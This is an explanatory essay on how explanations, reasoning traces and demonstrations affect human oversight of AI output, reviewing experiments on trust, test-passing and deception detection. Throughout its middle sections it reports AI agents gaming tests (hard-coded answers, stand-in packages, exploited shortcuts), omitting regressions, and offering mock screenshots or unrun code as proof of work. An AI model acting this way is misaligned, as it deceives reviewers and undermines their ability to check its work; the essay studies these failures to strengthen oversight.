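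The conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points. But they also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points. Palod and colleagues also write that only two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. In the table, summaries did so too, by smaller amounts.

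Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also counts against them. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% for those who saw full traces and 40.9% for those who saw two-sided arguments.

Still, people who had read the model's entire reasoning accepted more than half of its wrong answers, so the trace gave no visible help in catching errors. It did help people accept right answers, which is useful, but an overseer with a justified suspicion mostly needs help catching wrong ones. Two-sided arguments, discussed below as a possible remedy, may do better at this.

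Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for the comparisons. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 14.6-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. Similarly, acceptance of wrong answers did not change in the sample, but the true change could be a rise or fall of as much as about 14 points. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made several judgements and two of the four wrong answers were the same for everybody. The advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers is a difference of about seven judgements.

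The experiment also can't show that people dropped their doubts, because only participants who said they knew the answer immediately had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Who gained from the trace?

Before each judgement, participants said how well they knew the problem. The next table shows how often each group judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with time" | "I cannot solve this" |
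|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| **Full trace** | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| **Arguments on both sides** | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. But this group may be tiny, since seven correct judgements out of eleven would give the 63.6% figure. The result may therefore be only weak evidence that a trace makes such people doubt what they know.

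People who didn't know the answer did 12 to 14 points better with a trace. Those who thought they might solve the problem gained much less from a summary, which is worrying if most users see summaries. These groups are larger, but still small enough that chance could have affected the results.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a model that had no part in reaching the answer. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't.

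The published percentages imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the cases where people found the trace helpful and about 44% of the cases where they didn't. A helpful-seeming trace therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, almost the same as the invented figure for the agent's paragraph about the clock function. Someone who accepted every answer with a helpful-seeming trace and rejected the rest would have been right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. These figures may even overstate how well the helpfulness ratings tracked correctness, because people rated the trace after judging the answer, and some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

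Palod's participants had no particular reason to doubt one answer more than another. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), by contrast, the researchers told participants that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and about 81.5% of the time when they saw some. Long reasoning had no more effect than short. The rise is small, but the reasoning could not have supplied the missing information, so it didn't address the reason for the doubt.

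### Which errors do readers notice?

A trace can help careful readers only if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning to see which ones people would catch. Each of 800 participants saw one photograph of a social situation with a short description, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts matched the scenario's label in a published dataset, and half contradicted it.

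The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for flaws. They left some of it unchanged and edited the rest by removing an important step, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description. They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, all verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
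|---|---|---|---|
| **No error** | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| **Missing step** | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| **Invented detail** | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Most participants did not notice missing steps. These are harder to spot than contradictions or invented details, because the reader has to know what should have been there. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of it. An unfaithful trace that leaves out a hint has the same kind of flaw. Not every miss was necessarily careless, since some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

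These rates suggest that reading some reasoning and finding no error is fair evidence against a contradiction but poor evidence against a missing step. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning contains a contradiction. If the reader is as perceptive as Park's participants and finds no error, that chance should fall to about 27%. An even chance of a missing step should fall only to about 42%.

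When the verdict contradicted the label, people reported more errors but got no better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Reports rose by 23 points even when the reasoning had no error, about as much as they rose for contradictions and invented details, and more than they rose for missing steps. This is the opposite mistake to overtrust, and an overseer who starts out suspicious is likely to make it.

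#### Tone and agreement

Confident wording made people report fewer errors. When the reasoning used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These rates seem to include error-free reasoning, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues found the largest drop for missing steps, which readers were already worst at detecting. Tone made no clear difference to how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

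Agreement and trust, however, were strongly correlated (0.82). That doesn't show which caused which, because the same people answered both questions in one sitting. Comparing trust across verdicts gives better evidence, because the researchers chose the verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in a model with flawless reasoning averaged 4.45 when its verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't. Putting a contradiction in the reasoning behind a matching verdict lowered trust only to 3.10. A mismatched verdict therefore lowered trust nearly twice as much as a contradiction did.

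A sensible explanation is that people have their own views on whether behaviour is acceptable, so they can judge a moral verdict without reading the argument for it, and it is reasonable to trust a system less when it gets such a question wrong. But when the verdict seems right, readers have little reason to examine the steps. People who missed an error in the reasoning trusted the model about as much as people shown reasoning without errors. These findings may not extend to code or medicine, where an overseer may have no immediate view of the answer.

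### When is a trace worth reading?

A trace helps most when it contains a step the overseer can check without relying on the model. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a team of quiz players compared explanations from several AI systems and switched to one system's answer because its citation came from the text of the question. The answer was right. This is one anecdote, but the players had a good reason to switch, because they could check the citation against the question themselves.

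As with other explanations, the faithfulness of a reasoning trace matters more when the overseer can't check the steps and wants to know whether the model relied on something improper, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion. This is because a trace that omits an improper influence looks the same as one from a model that had no such influence.

A trace can also give an overseer a new reason for doubt. If the invoice agent noted in its trace that a login test was failing and that a longer timeout would make it pass, the reviewer would learn something that the agent's polished paragraph left out. Developers have AI models search traces for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

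But a flaw in the trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research that found the correctness of a trace to be only loosely correlated with the correctness of its answer. The reviewer who found that remark would have good reason to hold the patch back, but would still need to run the login test to find out whether the edit was faulty.

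## What does a successful demonstration show?

Suppose the agent runs the login test itself and sends the reviewer of the invoice patch a screenshot of a customer logged in to the shop. The screenshot seems more convincing than another paragraph of explanation, but how much it should reassure the reviewer depends on which of three claims they take it to support.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | For the login edit |
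|---|---|---|
| **It can work** | One genuine success | One customer's session ends on time |
| **It works reliably** | Many successes that nobody selected, in conditions like real use | Hundreds of varied sessions end on time |
| **It works for the reason supposed** | Success that depends on the supposed cause and not on others | The date fix logs customers out early only if someone undoes the edit |

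At best, the screenshot supports only the first claim. People can easily go on to accept the other two, as many Berliners did in 1904 when a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher called von Osten, had spent four years teaching him arithmetic, reading and music. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes two investigations of the horse. Pfungst, a psychologist, conducted most of the second.

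Many people suspected a trick, so in September 1904 a commission of 13 men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, met on two days for more than four hours each. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, with one man assigned to his head, another to his right hand and so on. Hans answered nearly everything correctly, including questions that two members asked him themselves, and nobody saw a signal. The commission ruled out tricks and any familiar kind of unintentional sign, and asked for a proper scientific study.

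The commission had also tried a more revealing test. Someone gave Hans a number while von Osten was away, then von Osten came back and asked Hans to use it in a calculation. In five such tests, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. Judging by the commission's records, he may have misunderstood, because the man who gave him the number had told him to repeat it. But the man gave that instruction only in the first two tests. In its published report, the commission said that it had run tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer, but left out how badly Hans had done.

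The commission was almost certainly right that von Osten wasn't cheating. But many readers concluded that Hans could think, which the commission had never said.

That autumn, Pfungst alternated between two versions of each test, changing one condition at a time.

| Test | Condition | Right answers with it | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading number cards** | Questioner knows the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
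| **Adding two numbers** | Questioners know the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| **Tapping a number, wearing blinders** | Hans can see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

For the addition test, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones where the questioner knew the answer. Hans failed the first kind but kept succeeding at the second, so nobody could blame the failures on tiredness. Pfungst then found that questioners unknowingly shifted their posture very slightly when Hans reached the right number, and that this cued him to stop tapping. Pfungst could get any answer he liked, without asking a question, by making the same movements on purpose.

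The commission had watched closely, but Pfungst arranged conditions in which a horse that could count would behave differently from one that read people's posture. When the questioner knows the answer, both horses tap correctly, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a thousand correct answers are no better evidence of counting than one. Watching more closely would probably not have helped, because even after Pfungst's discovery, spectators who knew which movements to look for reported that they couldn't see any.

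Von Osten's theory was that Hans could hear questions even when people only thought them. In 20 tests where von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, Hans got 19 wrong. In 28 tests where he believed the sound could get through, Hans got every one right. The theory was false, even though 47 of the 48 results agreed with it. Pfungst got correct answers without even thinking the question. Von Osten was giving the cues himself, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

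### One success out of how many tries?

Hans at least performed in front of his doubters. A demonstrator who works in private can try several times and show only the run that succeeded. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula for a system that succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

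A system that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a system works 95% of the time or only 20%. If they watch a single unselected run and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the 95% rate is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. If the demonstrator made ten tries and would have shown any run that succeeded, the ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.89, or 1.12. The recording could be identical in both cases, but in the second it is slightly weaker evidence than the agent's paragraph about the clock function in the earlier example.

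Current agents succeed at least once on far more tasks than they complete reliably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but every time on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate on a single attempt, 66.50%, but succeeded every time on 47.53% of the tasks. Many failed attempts also ended cleanly after making valid changes to the records, so they would have looked finished to anyone who didn't check the final state. Coding agents' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly fell two- to threefold when success required passing all three attempts instead of at least one.

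Agents can also report their results selectively. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, describes a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions (things that had got worse) it had recorded in the version it delivered. The researchers found nine reports to be unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, so such admissions seem more trustworthy than claims of completion.

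### How much do repeated successes prove?

If the reviewer sees every run and none of them fails, the *rule of three* gives a rough limit on how unreliable the system could still be. A system that fails with probability p on each independent trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

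(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The bound is about 10% after 30 such trials and about 1% after 300. The approximation is not accurate for a single success, but the exact bound is 95%, because a system that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of passing one test.

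If a reviewer tests 300 logins and they all work, up to about 1% of logins could still fail. In a shop with 10,000 logins a day, that would be up to about 100 failures a day.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but only after checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the reviewer only checks that customers can log in, 300 successful logins provide no evidence about when the sessions end.

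The trials must also resemble real use. Even if three hundred logins at midday succeed, sessions that run past midnight, when the date changes, could still fail often. Testers probably break this condition more often than any other, since it is much easier to repeat a convenient test than to think of an inconvenient one.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An automated test suite is a set of demonstrations that a program can rerun after every change, and for long coding jobs it may be the only check anyone makes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly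 half of those. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, and the estimate of one half is adjusted for that strictness.

Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, but others were just badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer usually can. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on the same benchmark in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were incorrect. If that is about right, passing these tests is quite good evidence that a patch fixes the bug, but much weaker evidence that a maintainer would want it.

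Weak tests account for some of the failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers examined 200 suspect benchmark tasks and set aside 32 because the tests were insufficient. But even sensible tests can miss much when an agent works towards them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

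Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. When a program's reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. When it had more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. One agent's supposed compiler was 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers.

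Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The term fits the compiler, but honest, unfinished work could have produced much of the rest of the gap. The reviewer sees the same passed tests in either case.

Telling an agent what will satisfy the reviewer can make its demonstration worse evidence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail and that only forbidden code, written to fit the test, could pass. Four of 68 agents cheated this way when the instructions didn't mention acceptance, compared with 30 of 68 when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's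 cheat accepted.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) used the same kind of test, one that no honest agent could pass. The agents had to set up software that needed a package they couldn't obtain. In one system, the agent got the tests to pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a stand-in for the package. With a rule against doing so, it still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system, a direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem reduced cheating to 0 of 16 runs. This is encouraging, but by the exact version of the rule of three, the true cheating rate could still be as high as about 17%.

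A good score can also have the wrong cause, as Hans's did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents would exploit them. In 291 of the 681 runs that two AI judges classified as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it in its write-up as a successful strategy. A reviewer could have found the problem by reading the write-up, but not from the score alone.

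### Evidence about the wrong object

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes an agent that built a mock web application and submitted a screenshot of it as proof of work on the real one. Such a screenshot can accurately show a working page and still be no evidence about the real application. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents doesn't show how common such fakes are, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to.

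Agents also offer evidence about the wrong thing without any sign that they plan to deceive. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client in place of the real services. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. Another agent reported that a website's latest fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version and the fix wasn't running yet. *AgentSWE* describes reports that code worked when its final version had never been run.

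In 56 of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something further worked. Most of these claims had a real edit or test behind them, which is partly why they were believable. The sample included only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded, so 56 in 339 isn't a rate for agents' reports in general.

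### Isn't a demonstration still better than talk?

There is a good case that a demonstration is stronger evidence than an explanation, because a test can fail in a way that a written explanation can't, and faking a result usually takes more work than asserting one. The 7.8% figure also suggests that most patches that pass decent tests do fix the bug. But an agent that can build a web application can also build a mock one, so the extra work may not be much of an obstacle.

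A demonstration is better evidence than an explanation when the doubter chooses the inputs and inspects the work itself. If the reviewer picks the inputs after the agent has finished, the agent can't fit its work to them or show only the ones that succeeded. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses this safeguard in its experiments. The agent can read the scoring program in its workspace, and sometimes edit it, but a separate evaluator recalculates the score on data the agent can't see.

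Inspecting the real object can be simple. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and declared the job done after eight. A separate auditing step read the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in. But *StructAgent* also reports cases in which the direct check matched out-of-date data and the screenshot revealed the mistake, so reading files directly isn't always better than looking at the screen.

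The doubter can still choose badly, as the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment did when they wrote mostly simple tests. A demonstration can also mislead when both conditions are met. Two members of the commission chose their own questions and put them to Hans himself, and he answered correctly because they knew the answers. The doubter therefore also has to ask what else could have produced the success, and repeat the test with that possibility removed.

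The reviewer of the invoice patch could start the shop from the exact code that will ship, log in with an account the agent has never used, and leave one session running past midnight. If the sessions end when they should, the timer isn't completely broken, though it could still fail for one customer in fifty.

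## Why does doubt stop when an account feels complete?

Experiments with medical students and quiz questions show that explanations change people's minds, but reveal little about why a doubt goes away when nobody has checked anything. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several compatible causes, and more than one may have affected the reviewer of the invoice patch. Much of the older evidence comes from people judging what other people told them, so applying it to AI output involves some guesswork.

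### The feeling of understanding

*The Fixation of Belief* (1877), an essay by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, describes doubt as "an uneasy and dissatisfied state from which we struggle to free ourselves". Belief is a calm state that we don't wish to leave, and inquiry is the struggle to get from doubt to belief. Peirce thought that the irritation of doubt was the only immediate motive for inquiry. If so, inquiry stops when the irritation does, whether or not the new belief is true, and a clear explanation can end the irritation as effectively as a good test. Peirce still preferred the scientific method to other ways of settling belief, partly because beliefs settled in those other ways tend to come unsettled.

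In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that both scientists and lay people treat a feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. But people may get this feeling from a bad explanation and not from a good one. Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think we could have predicted something once we know it. A reviewer who reads that two features share a clock function may feel that this was always the likely reason for the edit, and so find it easier to believe.

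Another philosopher, Henk de Regt, objected that Trout treats understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous. Trout's reply, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. It seems important to separate understanding from the feeling of it. A reviewer who understands the clock function can predict what undoing the login edit will do, but one who only feels they understand it may not be able to.

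Nguyen points out in *The seductions of clarity* that nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so we need a rough way to decide when we have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that we keep thinking when we feel confused and stop when things feel clear, even though that feeling is fallible, and calls clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic".

One ingredient of clarity is *fluency*, the ease with which we take in information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or in a legible font. Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach which found that fluency is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. People can also learn to rely on fluency less when it misleads them, but only if they find out that it has, and a reviewer who approves a faulty patch may never find out.

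Someone who wants to mislead people can exploit this habit. Because they don't have to be accurate, they can make an account as clear as possible, and it only has to satisfy readers until they stop looking for flaws. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple scores that institutions use to rank complicated things. Nobody has to intend the effect, since institutions often adopt such scores for good administrative reasons. Training on human approval might also produce false clarity by accident. This seems to have happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where models learned to write more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

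Nguyen offers all this as a plausible hypothesis and says it needs more empirical work. The closest thing to a direct test may be Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That is evidence that explanations can end inquiry, but not that a feeling of clarity causes this.

### Explaining a claim to yourself

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining why it might be true or imagining that it was. Koehler suggests that they temporarily assume the claim is true and ask how well it would explain the evidence. If so, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it.

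In a 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave students case histories of firefighters. Some students read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, while others read cases suggesting that they make worse ones. The researchers then told the students that the cases were invented. Even though they now knew their evidence was worthless, the students tended to keep the belief they had formed, especially if they had written an explanation for it.

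If this happens to overseers, an explanation could keep influencing them after it loses credibility. A reviewer who has worked out how the date fix might depend on the login timer could still find the connection convincing after learning that the agent often invents such connections.

Many experiments support the basic effect, but most of their participants weren't in the reviewer's position. They produced the explanations themselves and usually had no earlier doubt to overcome. Koehler's account implies that reading someone else's explanation could have the same effect, if following an argument means temporarily treating its conclusion as true. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* is more like the participants than a reviewer is, because he thought up innocent reasons for the missing rulings himself.

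People may also mistake an explanation for evidence. Deanna Kuhn's research found that people often confuse the two, and Brem and Rips (1995) build on it in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* by investigating when this happens. Suppose the reviewer asks how the agent knows that the date fix would log customers out, and the agent describes how a shared clock could cause this. The agent has explained why the claim might be true but has given no evidence that it is. A reviewer who doesn't notice the difference will think the agent has answered the question.

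### Questioning the source

In a series of experiments, questioning a speaker made people more likely to believe that speaker without making them better at telling lies from truths. Levine and McCornack (2001) call this the *probing effect* in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*.

Many researchers thought that speakers seem more honest when questioned because they notice the suspicion and try harder to seem honest. To test this, Levine and McCornack kept the speakers' behaviour the same. They filmed 17 students explaining their answers to a questionnaire, after changing some of the answers so that the students had to lie about those. After each answer, the interviewer asked the student to say a little more about the reason for it.

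The researchers chose clips of eight students, four of them lying, and edited the soundtrack to make four versions:

- The first kept the interviewer's neutral question.
- The second had a friendly question, which began "that sounds reasonable".
- The third had an openly sceptical one, which began "I don't think you really circled that".
- The last had no question, and ran the two parts of the student's answer together.

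Each of the 337 viewers saw one version. Viewers who heard a question judged the students more honest, although the students said and did the same things in every version, so the students' reactions can't explain the difference. The results also didn't fit the theory that questioning makes listeners more confident in their ability to spot lies and therefore more trusting.

Levine and McCornack then tested whether people assume that someone who has answered questions without slipping up is probably honest. A study of 136 people gave ambiguous results, and another of 143 people supported the idea. This rule of thumb would be sound if questions usually exposed liars. But almost anyone can answer "tell me a little more", so a liar is about as likely to get through that question as an honest person.

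Several experiments have found that speakers are judged more honest after being questioned, though the size of the effect varies a lot. Two earlier studies comparing questioned and unquestioned speakers found correlations of 0.22 and 0.57 between questioning and judged honesty. Bond, Malloy and colleagues looked for the opposite effect among prison inmates, whom they expected to be biased towards seeing lies. But inmates who judged by rule of thumb also found speakers more honest after questioning them. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls the effect "quite robust", although he has contributed much of the field's research.

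Asking better questions can be a very effective way to detect lies. Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014) describes an experiment in which experts who actively questioned people detected deception with 97.8% accuracy. Levine distinguishes merely hearing someone answer questions from strategic questioning, which draws out information that helps separate lies from truths.

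The invoice reviewer asked why the login file had changed, which was a lot like saying "tell me a little more". Asking which test fails without the edit, and then running that test, would have been more useful. All these experiments used human speakers, so questioning an AI system may not have the same effect. If it does, the reviewer would have believed the agent's paragraph more readily as a reply than as part of its original description of the patch.

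### Suspicion that finds no proof

Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* argues more broadly that people assume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't even think of the possibility of a lie. Once suspicious, they look for evidence of deceit. If they don't find enough to conclude that someone is lying, they may remain suspicious or go back to believing the person.

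This reverses the burden of proof for an overseer. A reviewer might drop a justified doubt about a patch because nothing has shown that the patch is faulty, when they should keep the doubt until the patch has been shown to be sound.

In a deception experiment that Levine and McCornack published in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious judged more messages honest than dishonest. Levine (2021) adds in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, so their overall accuracy does not improve. Suspicion therefore seems to lower people's acceptance of true and false claims alike, just as explanations often raise it, without helping people tell them apart.

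Levine says that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims, but Stel and van Dijk (2021) disagree with him about distrust. In *Response*, they report that people they had made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. They think distrust leads people to rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine finds this implausible because the signs people look for are mostly useless rather than misleading. On either view, distrust alone doesn't help people tell lies from truths.

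Street argues that people with little to go on make an informed guess from the context rather than believing by default. They usually guess that a speaker is honest because most speakers are. One way to compare the theories would be to tell reviewers, truthfully, that most patches in a batch are faulty. If Street is right, reviewers who read an inconclusive explanation should lean towards rejecting the patch, whereas if Levine is right, some may go back to believing the agent after failing to find a fault.

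*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI system had invented. It is an essay rather than an experiment, and the theory best explains people who never become suspicious, while the invoice reviewer did become suspicious.

General wariness of AI may not be enough to protect people. In experiments on investment decisions, published in November 2026, general distrust of AI did not reduce its influence on what people decided. This fits the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour.

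### Quotations and shared words

People who can't easily judge whether an explanation is sound may judge it by features that are easier to see. *AI, Take the Wheel* looked for such features in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer. Grasp of the question predicted right answers with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning with 72%. The best predictors of what players chose were more superficial, including quotations (70%), similarity in meaning (66%) and word overlap (63%). Only one feature, how far the explanation rested on evidence such as clues in the question, was among the six best predictors of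 both.

The AI systems were right about 59% of the time, so calling every answer right would be about 59% accurate. A language model scored the explanations for coherence and grasp of the question, and its scores might reflect qualities that people under time pressure can't notice. The study can't show that quotations caused players to choose an answer. Even if they did, players may have been partly sensible to prefer quotations they could check.

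Explanations also seem to have had little influence on these players' decisions. The researchers coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer, and explanations accounted for 4.4%, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AI systems and 35.0% for the players' own knowledge. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. For experienced people working in a team, an apparent second opinion may be more dangerous than a well-chosen quotation, as it nearly was for Sinan Can Demir in the GitHub malware case.

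### An answer in place of "I don't know"

An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right can often suspend judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI system offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

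Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

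In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2, no money** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Study 2, money** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
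| **Study 3, no money** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Study 3, money** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Study 4, no money** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Study 4, money** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, overall accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In Study 3, for example, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%, while declined answers fell by 30 points and right answers by 17. So the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have given right ones, not only when they would have declined to answer.

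Financial incentives helped a little. Participants who could earn or lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. They were also right more often when they had access to the AI. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

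Participants in Study 2 who had AI and had money at stake may have understood the risk of answering and misjudged only how likely they were to be right. Answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so answering would usually have seemed worth the risk. With no money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it.

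Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably expect good advice. The experiments show that people followed bad advice with too much confidence, but not that they were foolish to consult the AI. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, this would often be an improvement.

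The experiments have other limits as evidence about dropped doubts. They used a one-step design, so we can't identify who changed their mind. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The researchers also told the model to answer briefly, so the results are more about answers than explanations. If a short answer can stop people saying "I don't know", an account may not have to feel very complete for people to stop doubting.

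### When checking costs too much

Dropping a doubt can also be a reasonable way to save effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argued from their maze experiments. A check is worth making when the loss it would probably prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check.

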